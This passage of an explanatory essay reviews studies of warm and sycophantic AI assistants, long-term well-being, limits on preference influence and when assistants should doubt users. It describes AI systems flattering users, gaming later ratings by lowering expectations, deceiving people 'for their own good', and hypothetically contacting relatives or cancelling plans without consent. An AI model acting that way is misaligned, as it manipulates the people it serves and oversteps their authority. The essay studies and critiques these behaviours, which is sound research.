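The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the model's replies warmer and more geared towards building a relationship, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the vector. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

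| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference |
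| Social health after a month | No clear difference |

(The points are percentage points of each rating scale.)

Mood after the warm conversations fell by 0.12 points a session, or more than two points over the month. The small fall after cold conversations could have been due to chance. The trial was precise enough to show that a difference in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

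Ruth's mood reports may well have been accurate, but they are poor evidence about the rest of her day, because the assistant asked for them only after its own conversations with her. It should also ask at other times.

The health measures were questionnaires as well, so the trial mostly compared one kind of report with another. Kirk and colleagues also checked attachment through behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. Overall, 44% did, with the highest rate among users of a moderately warm version. But users of the warm versions as a group weren't clearly more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, so the behaviour only partly supports the reports of attachment.

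Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being doesn't improve. So when a user follows a value learner's advice, that is poor evidence that the advice was good.

### When flattery changes how people see their friends

Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict and more dependent on the AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophantic AI over several weeks. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in total.

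In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others, but their general emotional well-being was no different after three weeks.

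They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises people's expectations of friends and family.

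If they are right, a learner that compared Ruth's ratings of her friendships before and after such a month might conclude that her friends had become less kind, when only her standard had changed. But the sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice, and following it may have made some people's conversations worse. The measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

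In another of the studies, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best. A developer who relied on this choice would pick the sycophantic chatbot, even though the people who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

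### Preferences that change with use

Using an AI system can also change whom people want to talk to. In Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*,

 the researchers worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

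The preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people who discussed personal matters, but barely changed among those who discussed impersonal ones. The researchers had randomly assigned people to topics, which makes it more likely that the conversations caused the change.

This doesn't mean anyone was manipulated. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI as more supportive after a five-minute conversation than they had expected, so they may simply have learned something. Participants also reported only their preferences, so we don't know whether they saw less of their friends. But an assistant that learns Ruth's preferences after a month of personal conversations is partly learning its own effect on her. If it then offers itself more often because she prefers it, it may strengthen that preference.

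### Asking again later

One remedy is to judge a conversation by how users fare afterwards rather than by how it feels at the end. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later, for example about whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. They could also choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would.

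Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not reveal this.

Asking people again later should reveal which pleasures fade, but it can't distinguish a better life from lower expectations. Suppose flattery raises Ruth's rating by 1 point, and the effect halves every week. A better job raises it by 0.4 points permanently, and so does persuading her to expect less from life.

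| Method | Gain in her rating today | Gain after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| A better job | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lower expectations | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A system trained on Ruth's rating today would learn to flatter her. One trained on her later rating would learn to do something whose effect lasts until then, and lowering her expectations may be easier than finding her a job. Training on regret has the same weakness, because if the assistant convinces Ruth that she could never have coped with nursing, she won't regret leaving it.

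Some people will also stop answering. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Shi and colleagues' month-long study, fewer than two-fifths met the requirements for the final analysis. Someone who stops using an assistant because it made her miserable may never fill in its follow-up survey. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could threaten privacy. They reply that developers already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives, without this kind of check.

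They also suggest judging each reply by signs that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. This doesn't require a new report from the user each time, but someone has to establish that these signs predict better lives, which will probably require reports.

Keeping some follow-ups out of training would be safer. If Ruth's sister rates how Ruth seems and the assistant never receives a reward based on those ratings, it has less opportunity to learn how to influence them. This protection weakens if the developer keeps trying new versions until the sister's ratings look good, because choosing a version by its ratings is also a form of optimisation.

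### Limits on changing people

Developers could instead limit how much a system may change a person. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing how someone's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. In slightly simplified form, their limits are

total influence = sum of the gaps at each step ≤ B

gap at any one step ≤ δ

where a gap is the distance between the person's expected preferences in the two cases.

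Suppose Ruth's wish to return to nursing would have stayed at 50 out of 100 without the assistant, but with it falls to 48, 46, 44 and 42 over four weeks. The gaps from the baseline are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20. If the total limit B is 15 and the weekly limit δ is 10, the assistant has exceeded the total limit without exceeding the weekly one. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but in their formula it caps how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any time. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

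The limits don't depend on Ruth being pleased with the result, so they do more than postpone the problem to a later report. But the assistant has to estimate both what she wants now and what she would have wanted without the assistant. If she is becoming addicted to gambling, a rule that protects the path she is already on would protect the addiction. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and don't settle what the limits and the baseline should be.

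They also require that the person, judging by their final preferences, approve of what happened. By itself, this moves the problem to a later report, because an assistant could satisfy the requirement by changing Ruth until she approves. The limits on influence narrow that loophole, as does a further rule that the system must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what she wants.

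A system trained only on results could instead learn to lie to people for their own good. For example, *Position*, the paper by Kazeev and Phan that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations, points out that inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", since one deceives for approval and the other for better outcomes. They would forbid both by making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh.

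This would stop the assistant from telling Ruth that good meditators are rarely tense if it didn't believe that. A developer can also compare what the assistant says with what it appears to believe, without asking Ruth anything. But a comparison with people who are worse off can be true and still lower her standards. Kazeev and Phan also argue that nobody can flatter an outcome. That works for a business plan, since the business either survives or fails, but when the outcome is how someone feels, measuring it usually means asking them.

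### What to do about the smoker

Even an assistant that influences people very little has to decide when to act against what they say. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open for the smoker who thinks his habit does little harm. When he asks for cigarettes, an assistant could order them, act on what he would want if he knew the truth, or tell him about the risks and ask whether he still wants the cigarettes.

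Deferring to the man is simple and leaves him in charge of his own life. But it means his false belief determines the outcome, and it is harder to defend if an assistant has encouraged that belief.

Acting on what the smoker would want if he had true beliefs corrects the mistake, provided that the assistant can work out what that is. De Font-Reaulx's formula for the value of an outcome shows how hard this is. Suppose smoking is worth +3 to the man in itself, and he puts its effect on his health at −1, for a total of +2. If the true effect, given how much he cares about his health, is −8, the total is −5 and he would stop. But if he cares much less about his later years, the effect might be −2, and he would carry on with a total of +1. A real assistant would have to estimate how much he cares. Many smokers also know the risks already.

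If the assistant asks the man before acting, it can use his answer instead of its own guess. It should give him the facts before it asks. Kazeev and Phan note that the question "What would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" is only a partial solution, because people's existing beliefs can influence how they answer it. A man who is sure that smoking is harmless may not take the question seriously. How the assistant presents the facts may also sway him, but he can still dispute, check or ignore them.

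The true-belief approach also requires an established truth. Doctors know a great deal about smoking, so an assistant can correct a smoker's mistakes about it, but it can't correct Ruth's belief that there is no self in the same way. Kanwal and Tran restrict their rule about beliefs to factual errors for a similar reason, and they urge caution where reliable evidence is limited. If Ruth stops saving for her old age because of that belief, the assistant can still tell her what her pension will be and ask whether she is content with it.

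### Wrongly doubting and wrongly trusting

How sure an assistant needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a report is right. Acting against the report has an expected cost of p × the cost of wrongly doubting, and trusting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly trusting. Doubt is worth acting on only when

p < cost of wrongly trusting ÷ (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly doubting)

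Suppose Ruth says she is fine after two weeks of very bad sleep. If she is wrong and the assistant does nothing, the harm is 10. For simplicity, assume any of the responses below would prevent it.

| What the assistant does | Cost if Ruth was right | Worth doing if the chance that she is right is below |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions her sleep and suggests a check-up | 1 | 91% |
| Tells her sister without asking | 10 | 50% |
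| Cancels her meditation retreat without asking | 40 | 20% |

If the assistant is 85% sure that she is fine, it should still suggest the check-up, but it shouldn't contact her sister or cancel anything. Asking is usually the best response to doubt because it does little harm if the doubt is mistaken.

The balance changes when someone reports pain. If Ruth asks for a mild painkiller, wrongly trusting her might do 2 units of harm, from an unnecessary dose, while wrongly doubting her might do 10. The assistant should refuse only if the chance that she is in pain is below 17%. The harm of doubting also includes the insult of being disbelieved, which is worse when prejudice is the reason.

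These numbers are invented, and an assistant that chooses its own could justify almost anything. It also makes the same kind of mistake with everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in 2025, so a rule that led ChatGPT to wrongly doubt one user in a thousand could affect half a million people. A doctor who misjudges patients does much less damage, and those patients can see another doctor.

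Ruth can make the assistant's doubt less harmful by giving permission in advance, for example by saying, "If I sleep badly for a week, tell my sister, even if I say I'm fine." Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish such "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them keep to their own goals, from imposing goals on them. With Ruth's permission, the assistant would be acting against what she says that week because of what she said earlier. She should be able to withdraw the permission, though perhaps not instantly, since she may want to withdraw it just when it is meant to apply.

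### What OpenAI asks of its models

The approach in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is closest to asking first. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should avoid steering people with an agenda, but also clarify assumptions and offer critical feedback. For the smoker, that would seem to mean correcting his belief and then leaving the choice to him.

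The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets users or developers override many of the defaults, because no default suits everyone. This respects people who don't want a lecture every time they buy cigarettes. But Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users choose a style will reduce sycophancy much, since most people in their study chose the sycophantic chatbot. The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose could also do little to reduce it if the mode attracts mainly people who already welcome criticism. People might choose more wisely if developers asked them before a difficult conversation instead of right after a pleasant one.

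Training can also produce a model that breaks its developer's written policy. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, even when trial users like the new version.
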